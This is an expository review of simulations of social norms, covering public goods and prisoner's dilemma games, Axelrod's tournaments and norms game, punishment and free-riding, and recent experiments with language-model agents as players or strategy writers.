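# Social Norms, Cooperation and Free-Riding in Simulations of Artificial Agents

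## The games, the agents and what counts as a norm

Simulations of social norms are computer experiments in which a researcher has a group of artificial agents play a game many times and records who cooperates, who doesn't and how the others respond. The games are social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. People face such situations constantly, from paying taxes to sharing a kitchen, and they handle many of them with norms, informal rules that a group maintains by how its members treat those who follow or break them. With a simulated group, a researcher can switch off one means of enforcement, change nothing else, and run the same history a thousand times, which is impossible with a real village.

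The games have hardly changed since the 1980s, but the agents have changed a good deal. The early agents were short fixed programs. Neural networks that learn by trial and error came later, and since about 2023 many researchers have used language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

### The public goods game

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) opens with an example from the 1979 oil crisis, when American drivers waited in long queues for petrol and fistfights broke out after some of them cut in. An orderly queue benefits everyone in it, but each driver would do better by jumping it as long as the others keep their places. If they all push in, they are served no sooner on average and the wait is more unpleasant. A queue-jumper is a free-rider, an agent that enjoys a shared benefit without doing its share to provide it.

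The public goods game reduces this to numbers. Each of *n* players holds an endowment of *e* tokens and, at the same moment as the others, puts some amount *c* into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor *r* and divides the result equally among all the players, whoever contributed. Player *i* finishes the round with

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{r \sum_{j} c_j}{n}$$

Fehr and Gächter used four players, 20 tokens each, and a return to every player of 0.4 for each token in the pot, which is a factor of 1.6 split four ways. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 80 becomes 128 and each player takes 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. Now let one player hold back while the other three pay in full. The pot of 60 becomes 96, everybody receives 24, and the free-rider still has its own 20, so it ends with 44 against the contributors' 24. From the point of view of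 a single player, the full set of possibilities looks like this:

| Other players who contribute 20 | Payoff from contributing 20 | Payoff from contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more tokens by holding back. A player who puts a token in the pot gets back only 0.4, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. Individual and group interests conflict in this way whenever the multiplication factor is above 1 and below the number of players, and the conflict sharpens as the group grows. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven language-model agents 20 tokens each and used the same factor of 1.6. When all seven share one pot, each token returns about 0.23 to its giver, so a player who contributes everything loses a net 15 tokens instead of 12.

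Repeating the game doesn't automatically increase cooperation. Fehr and Gächter told their human subjects that the game would last exactly ten rounds. A player who cares only about money has no reason to give in round ten, and so has no later cooperation to protect by giving in round nine. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the commons

The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case, in which each player either cooperates or defects. In the version used in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. The paper distinguishes greed (getting 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator) from fear (getting 1 instead of 0 against a defector) as motives for defecting. The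 table above contains both, since a defector gets 44 instead of 32 in one case and 20 instead of 8 in the other. Group size changes how a wronged player can respond. With two players, refusing to cooperate next time hurts only the one who cheated, but in a group of four, a player who stops contributing hurts the two loyal contributors as much as the free-rider.

In a commons game, agents take from a shared resource instead of contributing to a shared pot. For example, a pond might hold 100 fish, and whatever remains at the end of each season doubles, up to 100. Five fishers can catch ten each every season indefinitely, but if they catch twenty each, the pond is empty after one season. Whoever catches an extra fish keeps it, but all five lose its offspring. Overfishing also leaves fewer fish for later seasons, whereas the pot in a public goods game starts afresh every round. Some designs combine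 the two games. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses a four-player game in which each agent chooses every round between harvesting apples and cleaning. Only harvesting earns a reward, but the resource deteriorates unless enough agents clean.

### How the agents change their behaviour

A rule-based agent is a fixed program or a few numbers. For a repeated prisoner's dilemma four probabilities are enough: how likely the agent is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Such an agent never reconsiders. What changes is how many agents carry each strategy, usually through payoff-biased imitation, in which strategies that earn more get copied more often. Under a common form of the rule, an agent with payoff π_F looks at a randomly chosen role model with payoff π_R and takes over the role model's strategy with probability

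$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_R - \pi_F)}}$$

The number β sets the strength of selection. At zero, the agent copies the other player with probability 0.5. At very large values, as *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) explains, it almost always adopts the better strategy. With β = 0.1 and the four players above, a contributor earning 24 who compares itself with the free-rider earning 44 copies it with probability 0.88, while the free-rider copies the contributor with probability 0.12. So free-riding spreads, even though each player earns only 20 when everyone free-rides and would earn 32 if everyone contributed.

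Imitation can only spread strategies that are already present, so the modeller adds mutation, in which an agent occasionally picks a strategy at random. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, used this imitation rule with mutation and scaled the payoff difference by the number of games. With 100 agents and one mutation per 10,000 updates, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 agents and one mutation per 100 updates, populations reached the highest possible payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas he tried. Whether cooperation evolves in such a model therefore depends partly on the population size and mutation rate.

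It is also unclear whether people learn by imitation, which requires them to see what others earn. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which imitation accounted for about 62 per cent of people's strategic choices, and others in which people responded to what their neighbours did but not to what those neighbours earned.

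Reinforcement-learning agents need no view of anybody else's payoff. Each one learns from its own rewards. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps a score Q(s, a) for every action *a* in every situation *s*, mostly picks the action with the highest score, and occasionally tries another at random. After each round it corrects the score of what it just did:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\text{reward} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

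Here α is the speed of learning, *s′* is the situation that follows, and γ is the weight on future rewards. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is zero, and the agent's score for free-riding is 30. It free-rides, receives 44, and the score rises to 31.4. With γ near 1, the agent would also count how free-riding affects its later rewards, which can lead it to cooperate. What the agent can learn also depends heavily on what the modeller includes in *s*. Zheng and colleagues note that many early models gave the agent only its own last action, so it could not respond directly to what others had done.

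Leibo and colleagues replaced the table of scores with a neural network and put the agents on a grid, where they collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed a rival. The agents have no single action for cooperating, so the researcher has to judge cooperation from an agent's whole policy, for instance how often it fires, and choose where to draw the line. Each agent also treats the others as part of its environment, so that environment keeps changing as the others learn.

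In most experiments with language-model agents, researchers don't retrain the model during the game; its behaviour changes between rounds because the text it receives changes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave each agent the rules, the payoff formula in words, its running total, a record of its own last five rounds (including the reasons it had written down) and anonymous records of what the others had done. The agent answered with a number of tokens and a justification. The researchers gave the agents no goal, whereas the prompts in *CoopEval* (2026) include the objective of maximising the agent's total points.

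Language-model agents choose their actions from the text they are given, rather than through copying or reward, so details of that text can change the result. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds the agents could see. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated in 92 per cent of prisoner's dilemma choices with two rounds of history and in 21 per cent with eighty. When the researchers replaced the real history with an invented, cooperative one of the same length, much of the lost cooperation returned across the settings they tested. That looks like a response to evidence, though an odd one. The same can't easily be said of a result in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), where swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage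 points. A strategy defined by four probabilities is not sensitive to wording, but language-model agents can be, so a result that rests on a single wording deserves some suspicion.

### What counts as a norm

If all the agents in one of these simulations contribute 20 tokens every round and reduce the payoff of any agent that doesn't, do they have a norm?

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and others often punish those they see acting differently. This definition suits modellers well because they only have to count how often agents conform and how often they punish, and because it allows a norm to be partly established. It also covers harmful norms as well as useful ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) collects the objections. Some norms involve no sanctions, and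 people often conform when nobody could catch them. Punishing also leaves the punisher worse off, so it is unclear who will do it. And in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting is both the offence and the only available penalty, so an observer who sees a defection can't tell which it was. This is a particular problem in simulations, where the record of moves is often the only evidence.

In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, social norms depend on people's expectations. Someone follows a norm because they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. If they lose either belief, they no longer want to conform. Holding both beliefs changes how a player ranks the outcomes of a game. In a plain prisoner's dilemma, a player's best outcome is to defect against a cooperator. For someone who accepts a norm of cooperation,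 that outcome ranks third of four, below mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so cooperating becomes the sensible reply to a cooperator.

Bicchieri's account separates norms from conventions, which are shared choices among equally workable options, such as which side of the road to drive on. Each agent wants to follow a convention once the others do, so nobody needs a threat to follow it. A norm of contributing is different because the more the others contribute, the more there is to free-ride on. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) applies the distinction to AI agents, where conventions lack the expectation of sanctions. On Bicchieri's account, a norm can also exist where people don't follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could demand a share. Sharing had almost stopped, but the norm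 of sharing still explained this behaviour. However, an agent defined only by four probabilities has no beliefs about anyone's expectations, so on this account a population of such agents could punish free-riders indefinitely without having a norm.

Anagnou and Salge (*In Search of Machine Normativity*, 2026) want a definition of a norm that applies to any kind of agent. They borrow their approach from animal research, which faces the same problem, and propose three tests.

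1. A regularity exists: agents' behaviour becomes more alike across the population.
2. The regularity disappears when agents can no longer affect one another's stakes, a stake being anything an agent acts as if it cares about. There is one exception. If the same community kept the regularity up by reward or punishment earlier, and it has outlived them, it still counts, as with habits that people have internalised.
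3. Different runs under similar conditions can settle on different regularities.

Animals that all drink at the only water hole in a dry landscape fail the removal test, because the landscape keeps them there, not the other animals. Language models that give up a correct answer when the prompt shows several participants agreeing on a wrong one also fail it, because those participants are lines of text that nothing the model does can affect. High-frequency trading firms do affect each other, but they fail the third criterion because every market of that design produces the same race for speed, towards the same limit. That race cut the round-trip time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13 by cable, and then to 8.5 by microwave.

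The naming game shows how broad this definition is. Two language-model agents, drawn at random from a population of 24, each pick a name from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Populations settle on one name, the agents' choices affect each other's scores, and the winning name differs between runs. Anagnou and Salge therefore count the shared name as a norm, though for Bicchieri it would be a convention. They base this on the experiment's design, since nobody ran the removal test. Bin Tareaf's results give a reason to run it. When each agent saw the names in its own shuffled order, seven of eight models took one and a half to two and a half times as long to agree, so some of the quick agreement had come from the shared order rather than from the agents' interactions.

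Whether a regularity counts as a norm under Anagnou and Salge's definition can also depend on group size. They describe follow-up work with pairs of competing words in which, above a certain population size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Above it, the regularity is no longer a norm by their definition, although each agent still gains by matching and loses by not matching, just as in smaller populations.

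The same thing could happen to the contributors who punish free-riders. If every run ended with full contribution under threat of punishment, Axelrod would see a firmly established norm, but Anagnou and Salge would have to say that the structure of the game had forced the outcome. That seems a serious drawback of the third test. Most simulation studies use a definition closer to the first two, in which a norm is a regularity of behaviour in a group that exists because of how members react to conformity and violation.

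## Retaliation between two partners who keep meeting

The simplest reaction to a violation is to stop cooperating with whoever committed it. This is direct reciprocity, in which agents help or refuse a partner according to how that partner treated them. The two agents only have to recognise each other, remember what happened and have a good chance of meeting again, without any need for an authority or onlookers.

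### Axelrod's tournaments

Before he wrote about norms, Robert Axelrod studied how one should play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes how he invited game theorists to submit computer programs and played them against each other. Two cooperators got 3 points each (the reward, R) and two defectors got 1 each (the punishment, P). A defector who met a cooperator got 5 (the temptation, T), and the cooperator got 0 (the sucker's payoff, S).

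Fourteen programs entered the first tournament, whose results were published in 1980. Each played 200 moves against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. Constant mutual cooperation would earn a program 600 points per match, and constant mutual defection would earn it 200. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won with an average of 504 points and was also the simplest entry. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move.

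The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that never defect first, except perhaps in the last few moves. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the other programs averaged 401. Since the nice programs got about 600 points from one another, their ranking depended on their scores against the others, above all a program called DOWNING. DOWNING estimated how strongly its opponent reacted to its moves, but it initially assumed no reaction, so it always opened with two defections. Tit for tat corrected that estimate by promptly retaliating and just as promptly returning to cooperation. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full score table, which shows that tit for tat earned 597 points against DOWNING, while the program that finished third overall earned 158.

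Axelrod noticed that a more forgiving program, tit for two tats, would have won if anyone had entered it. It defects only after two defections in a row. He sent this analysis to everyone who wanted to enter a second tournament, which drew 62 programs from six countries. This time each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so nobody could plan a final defection. Rapoport entered tit for tat again, and it won again. Someone also entered tit for two tats, which came 24th. One of its opponents, TESTER, defected on the first move to test whether the other player would retaliate. If the other player did, TESTER cooperated and then played tit for tat. If not, it soon began defecting on every other move, which tit for two tats never punished. TESTER finished 46th because many other programs did retaliate.

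Axelrod then gave each program a share of the next generation in proportion to its score, and repeated this for a thousand generations. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that wasn't nice, grew for about two hundred generations by exploiting weak programs. As those died out, its score fell, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct too. Tit for tat was by then the most common program and was still growing faster than any other. However, no new strategies could appear in this simulation, so it tested tit for tat only against the programs people had submitted.

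### When tit for tat holds off defection

Let *w* be the probability that a round is followed by another. A player who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner earns R in every round, for an average total of R/(1 − *w*). Could the player do better by defecting?

Tit for tat reacts only to the last move, so there are just two alternatives to check. Whenever the partner is about to cooperate, the player faces the same situation as at the start, and whatever was best then is best again. One plan is to defect in every round, which earns T once and P ever after. The other is to defect, cooperate for one round while the partner retaliates, and then defect again, which earns T and S in turn. Steady cooperation is at least as good as constant defection if

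$$\frac{R}{1-w} \ge T + \frac{wP}{1-w}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

and at least as good as alternating if

$$\frac{R}{1-w} \ge \frac{T+wS}{1-w^2}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w \ge \frac{T-R}{R-S}$$

With Axelrod's payoffs the two thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3, so the chance of meeting again has to be at least 2/3, which means an average of at least three rounds per match. In his second tournament that chance was 0.99654. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, concludes from results like these that people should usually divide one large exchange into many small ones with an uncertain end when they can.

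The condition ensures only that defection is not profitable against tit for tat. Unconditional cooperation earns exactly the same payoff as tit for tat when the two meet, so payoff-biased imitation does nothing to stop unconditional cooperators from becoming common. Once they are common, defectors can exploit them. Tit for tat is therefore not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense.

A population of defectors can also resist tit for tat. Suppose *w* is 0.9. A defector among defectors earns 10 points per match, and a lone tit-for-tat player earns 9 because it cooperates in the first round. But two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, so tit-for-tat newcomers do better than the defectors around them if they play more than one match in 21 with each other. Cooperation can therefore start from a small cluster, though not from a single agent.

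### What one mistake does

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating, and in round 2 one of them defects by accident. The left-hand pair in the table below shows what follows (C is cooperation, D is defection, and the player who erred is listed first).

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay, lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D (mistake), C | D (mistake), C |
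| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

In round 3 the wronged player retaliates, while the other copies its partner's earlier cooperation. They swap roles in every round after that, averaging 2.5 points each per round instead of 3. Only another mistake can end this pattern, and it is as likely to lead to constant mutual defection as to restore mutual cooperation. Over a very long match with rare mistakes, the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player then averages 2.25 points per round, the same as if both had chosen their moves by tossing a coin.

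Deliberate defections set off the same feud. In Axelrod's first tournament, a program called JOSS played tit for tat but defected 10 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated. Against tit for tat, it did this on move 6, and the two programs then took turns defecting. It did it again on move 25, and from then on both defected on every move. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236, when each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

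Generous tit for tat ends feuds by cooperating with some probability *g* after a defection. A higher *g* ends a feud sooner but lets a partner gain more by defecting on purpose. In a long match at Axelrod's payoffs, a single deliberate defection gains 2 points. If the player then returns to cooperation, it loses 3 points in the next round with probability 1 − *g*. The defection brings no net gain on average as long as 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, so *g* can be as high as 1/3. At that value, a mistaken defection leads to an average of two retaliatory defections before the pair cooperates again.

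Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5, and changes it if it earned 0 or 1. When two players use this rule and one defects by mistake, that player earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and return to cooperation. The rule also exploits unconditional cooperators, which cause problems for tit for tat, because after one accidental defection against such a partner it keeps defecting. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported in 1993 that it outperformed tit for tat in evolutionary simulations with errors. Its weakness is that it tries cooperating every second round with a partner who always defects. With Axelrod's payoffs, that defector alternates between earning 5 and 1, for an average of 3, the same as cooperators earn. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were any larger, always defecting against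 win-stay, lose-shift would earn more than cooperating with it.

### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson surprised people who had worked on this game for decades with *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. The paper describes strategies that let one player fix a relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. Press and Dyson called them zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their proof.

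There is a shorter way to see why such strategies exist. Take an agent defined by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round. Over a long match its probability of cooperating can't keep rising or falling, so the changes from round to round average out to zero. The agent's designer can choose the four probabilities so that after every outcome the change is proportional to

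(own payoff − P) − χ (partner's payoff − P)

for some number χ. If the changes average out to zero, this quantity must too. So the long-run averages, *s* for the agent and *s′* for its partner, satisfy

$$s - P = \chi\,(s' - P)$$

With χ = 3, the agent's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times its partner's. At Axelrod's payoffs, one such extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting its partner and 0 after mutual defection. The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 points per round and the extortioner 3.73. With χ = 1 the two payoffs must be equal, and tit for tat is one such strategy.

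Extortion works on a partner that adapts and doesn't mind being behind. It works less well in an evolving population, because extortioners also meet each other. Neither can get three times the other's gain unless both gains are zero, so both end up with 1 point per round. They get no more than that from tit for tat. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of zero-determinant strategies demonstrates that winning is not everything*, found that such strategies lose out in evolving populations unless they can recognise their own kind. Christian Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, found that extortioners persisted in very small populations, where lowering a neighbour's score is worth almost as much as raising one's own. In larger populations, extortioners helped to break up groups of defectors and were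 then replaced by cooperators.

Replacing P with R in the equation produces generous strategies. With χ = 2, the agent falls short of 3 points by twice as much as its partner does. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin showed, also in 2013, that generous strategies of this kind do well in large evolving populations. Like tit for tat, they never outscore their partners.

### Running the tournaments again

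Tit for tat won Axelrod's second tournament, but a different strategy might have won with different random numbers. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original Fortran code for all 63 strategies running again and repeated the whole tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the repetitions, and a program by Otto Borufsen, third in Axelrod's report, won 31 per cent. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat but has routines for getting out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation.

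The field suited tit for tat because many contestants had read about its first victory and written programs to get along with it. Players cooperated in 75 per cent of moves. When one to four modern strategies were added, tit for tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the tournaments. But when Knight and colleagues entered all 209 modern strategies, tit for tat dropped out of the top sixteen, and the best of the old entries, Borufsen's program, came sixteenth. Strategies that researchers had trained by automated search took eleven of the top thirteen places. They cooperated with each other and exploited weaker programs. In a separate tournament that added the strategies from an earlier contest by Stewart and Plotkin, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first and tit for tat fourth.

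Mistakes hurt tit for tat even among the original entrants. When 1 per cent of moves flipped at random, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and Borufsen's program fell to tenth but finished ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues admit that the comparison is a little unfair, because the contestants had no reason to prepare for errors.

Rapoport and colleagues questioned the scoring instead. They took the results of the first tournament, divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way, and sent the three group winners to a final. Tit for tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, and the program that had originally come second won 30 per cent. The margins in the finals were tiny. That program beat tit for tat by 600 points to 595. Two defections at the very end would produce this difference, and the program could time them because everyone knew the match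 would last 200 moves. The unpredictable ending of the second tournament removed this advantage, so the finding is a stronger criticism of Axelrod's first design than of tit for tat.

They also ranked the programs by matches won, which puts tit for tat last, with no wins. This objection is less convincing, because a program that always defects can never lose a match, and ranking by wins gives no value to mutual cooperation. Their point about payoffs is harder to dismiss. Axelrod tried only one set of payoff values, and they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different values produced different winners.

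The best strategy depends on the opponents, but reciprocating strategies do well against many different groups of them. These strategies need to be more forgiving when mistakes are common.

### Strategies written by language models

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, repeated Axelrod's tournament with language models as the contestants. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies in plain English, 25 each with instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and GPT-4o translated all of them into code. They asked for complete strategies because earlier work had found that models were poor at choosing one move at a time and sometimes failed to notice that an opponent was copying them. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds at Axelrod's payoffs, and in some of them each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping.

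The strategies then competed in populations of twelve agents. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy of that type for every match. After each round of matches, a copy of one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its score, replaced another agent chosen at random. This continued until all twelve shared an attitude. If attitude made no difference to payoffs, aggression would take over in 33 per cent of runs that started with four agents of each type, and in 67 per cent of runs that started with eight aggressive agents.

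In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran the same design on four newer models, with 500 runs per condition instead of 100. Zúñiga Bolívar's *Not a Monolith* (2026) added four Chinese models. The table gives the percentage of runs in which aggression took over under the plainest of three prompts.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Equal start | Equal start, 10% errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, 10% errors |
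|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 42 | 37 | 75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 44 | 19 | 77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 28 | 17 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 35 | 45 | 72 |

Without errors, aggression did worse than chance in every case, though only slightly for GPT-4o's aggressive majority. Axelrod's explanation applies here. In the first study, most cooperative and neutral strategies opened with cooperation and then played something close to tit for tat, so they earned about 3 points per round with each other and gave aggressors little to exploit. Qwen3-Max wrote the most purely aggressive strategies, which never cooperated and earned about 1 point per round against every opponent.

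Errors undid much of this. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make it harder to justify retaliating against aggressive strategies, because a defection might be an accident. Repeated retaliation between cooperative strategies also contributed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 per round against each other without errors and 2.07 with them.

When the researchers asked models to criticise and rewrite their strategies, the aggressive strategies usually became more successful. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they took over in 23 per cent of error-free runs from an equal start, up from 2 per cent. Zúñiga Bolívar sees a danger here, as Willis and colleagues did before him. But the rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.43 points per round against each other, compared with 1.00 before, so they were cooperating much of the time and their takeover is a much milder outcome than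 the label "aggressive" implies.

The differences between companies are also less certain than they look in the table. In the first of Zúñiga Bolívar's studies, each company's model translated its own strategies into code, so a poor translation could be mistaken for an unusual strategy. For the Chinese models he used one translator throughout, and when a second translator redid a tenth of the strategies, the aggressive share under the plain prompt changed by at most 4 points. A more fundamental limitation is that the prompt assigned the attitude, so none of these experiments measures how often a model would choose to be aggressive.

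Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, let models choose each move in seven tournaments against classic strategies. The tournaments produced almost 32,000 decisions with written reasons. Each match had a 10 or 25 per cent chance of ending after any round in most of the main conditions, and a 75 per cent chance in a stress test. The first two rates keep *w* above the 2/3 threshold for Axelrod's payoffs, and the third puts it far below. Google's models played aggressively and OpenAI's cooperatively, according to Zúñiga Bolívar's summary. He also notes a result in tension with his own. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found that newer models made outcomes worse in much larger populations that evolved by cultural rather than pairwise selection. Nobody has yet established whether the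 population size or the selection rule explains the difference.

### From pairs to groups

All these strategies depend on aiming the retaliation at one partner, which a player in the public goods game can't do. In the earlier four-player example, if one of the three contributors withholds its tokens in protest, the free-rider and the two remaining contributors each lose 8 tokens. The protester's earnings rise from 24 to 36 tokens, the same amount the free-rider now earns.

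Suppose all four players follow the nearest equivalent of tit for tat and contribute only if everyone else did so in the last round. A free-rider would earn 44 once and 20 in each later round, instead of a steady 32, so free-riding brings no gain on average if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. With twenty players, that threshold rises only to about 0.61. But if one player fails to contribute by mistake, the other three withhold in the next round, and after that nobody contributes, because each player has seen others withhold. Two tit-for-tat players would instead take turns withholding. If each player makes such a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, a group of four can expect its first after about 25 rounds and a group of twenty after five or six.

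If the players agreed to overlook one missing contribution, cooperation would survive an isolated mistake. But one of the four could then free-ride for the whole game, earning 44 tokens a round while the others earned 24 each.

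## Punishing free-riders, and punishing those who do not punish

Withholding a contribution hurts the whole group, whereas a fine hurts only the agent that pays it. Many simulations therefore add a costly punishment stage to each round, in which players see what the others gave and can pay to lower a particular player's payoff. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game for language models, agents could choose each round to join a group that allowed punishment, where spending one token took three from the target.

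At that rate, spending four tokens on punishment removes exactly the 12 tokens that the free-rider in the four-player example gained by withholding its contribution. Spending a fifth turns free-riding into a loss. The contributors benefit if the punishment gets the free-rider to contribute in just one later round, because each of them then earns eight more tokens, a total of 24 for the four or five spent.

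But each contributor would rather the other two paid. Suppose two of them buy two points each and the third buys none. The two punishers finish the round with 22 tokens each and the third contributor with 24. All three benefit equally if the free-rider starts contributing. The third contributor is a second-order free-rider, an agent that cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing to others. If all three contributors leave punishment to the others, nobody punishes and the original free-rider keeps its 44 tokens.

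Group size makes this second-order free-rider problem worse. With four players, a contributor who was sure that nobody else would punish could sensibly buy all four points itself, because it would get eight tokens back as soon as the free-rider contributed. With twenty players and the same multiplication factor, one more full contribution is worth only 1.6 tokens a round to each player, and it takes seven points to cancel the gain from free-riding. A lone punisher would recover the cost only after the former free-rider had contributed fully for five rounds.

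Payoff-biased imitation produces the same result without any reasoning. With β = 0.1, a punisher with 22 tokens copies a non-punisher with 24 with probability 0.55, while the non-punisher copies the punisher with probability 0.45. This bias against punishing is weak, but it lasts as long as there is somebody to punish. When there is nobody to punish, punishers and non-punishers earn the same, so imitation favours neither.

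Later models tried several remedies, such as competition between groups. Axelrod's, in 1986, was to punish the agents who fail to punish.

### The norms game

Axelrod began with a simulation that had ordinary punishment only, which he called the norms game. Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, set out its rules in enough detail to program them:

1. Each of 20 agents has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. Each trait takes one of eight values from 0/7 to 7/7, which the program draws at random at the start.
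2. Every agent in turn gets an opportunity to defect. The program draws a number S between 0 and 1, the chance that any given agent will see the defection. The agent knows S and defects if its boldness is greater.
3. A defection earns the defector 3 points and costs each of the other 19 agents 1 point.
4. Each of the others sees the defection with probability S. An agent that sees it punishes with a probability equal to its vengefulness, paying 2 points to take 9 from the defector.
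5. Four rounds make a generation. Agents whose total payoff is at least one standard deviation above the average then leave two copies of themselves, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. The program adds or removes copies at random to bring the population back to 20.
6. The program stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping when an agent is copied. This changes about one digit per generation in the whole population.

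If everybody defects, each agent gains 3 points and loses 19, so the game is a social dilemma. Whether a single defection pays depends on the punishment it attracts. On average, 19 × S agents see it, and if the average vengefulness of the others is V, the defector can expect

$$3 - 9 \times 19 \times S V = 3 - 171\,S V$$

points. This is positive only if S times V is below 3/171, or about 0.018. When V is one half, as it is on average at the start, defecting pays only if S is below 0.035, which happens in about one opportunity in 28. An agent with the lowest boldness above zero, 1/7, defects in one opportunity in seven, which is far too often.

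Boldness falls at first, as expected. Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues report in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* that two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two with little of either, and one with high vengefulness and very low boldness, which indicates an established norm. Axelrod concluded from these mixed results that the norm would collapse if the game went on long enough.

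He was right, and Mahmoud and colleagues' runs show how the collapse happens. Vengeful agents drive out the bold ones, but punishing lowers their own scores, so less vengeful agents overtake them. The resulting population neither defects nor punishes. In one run that state lasted until about the 60th generation, when a mutation produced a very bold agent. Nobody punished it, and its descendants took over. When they extended their ten runs to a million generations, all ten ended in collapse. Galán and Izquierdo got the same result in almost all of 1,000 runs, and showed mathematically that the only stable state is full boldness with no vengefulness.

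A single vengeful mutant can't rescue such a population. If the other 19 agents defect at every opportunity, they commit 76 defections in a generation. A fully vengeful agent sees about half of them and loses 76 points by punishing them. Each defector loses only 18 points, because the punishments are spread across 19 agents.

### The metanorms game

Axelrod then added what he called a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish violations. When an agent sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the 18 agents other than the defector and this bystander has the same chance S of noticing. An agent that notices punishes the bystander with a probability equal to its own vengefulness, again losing 2 points to take away 9.

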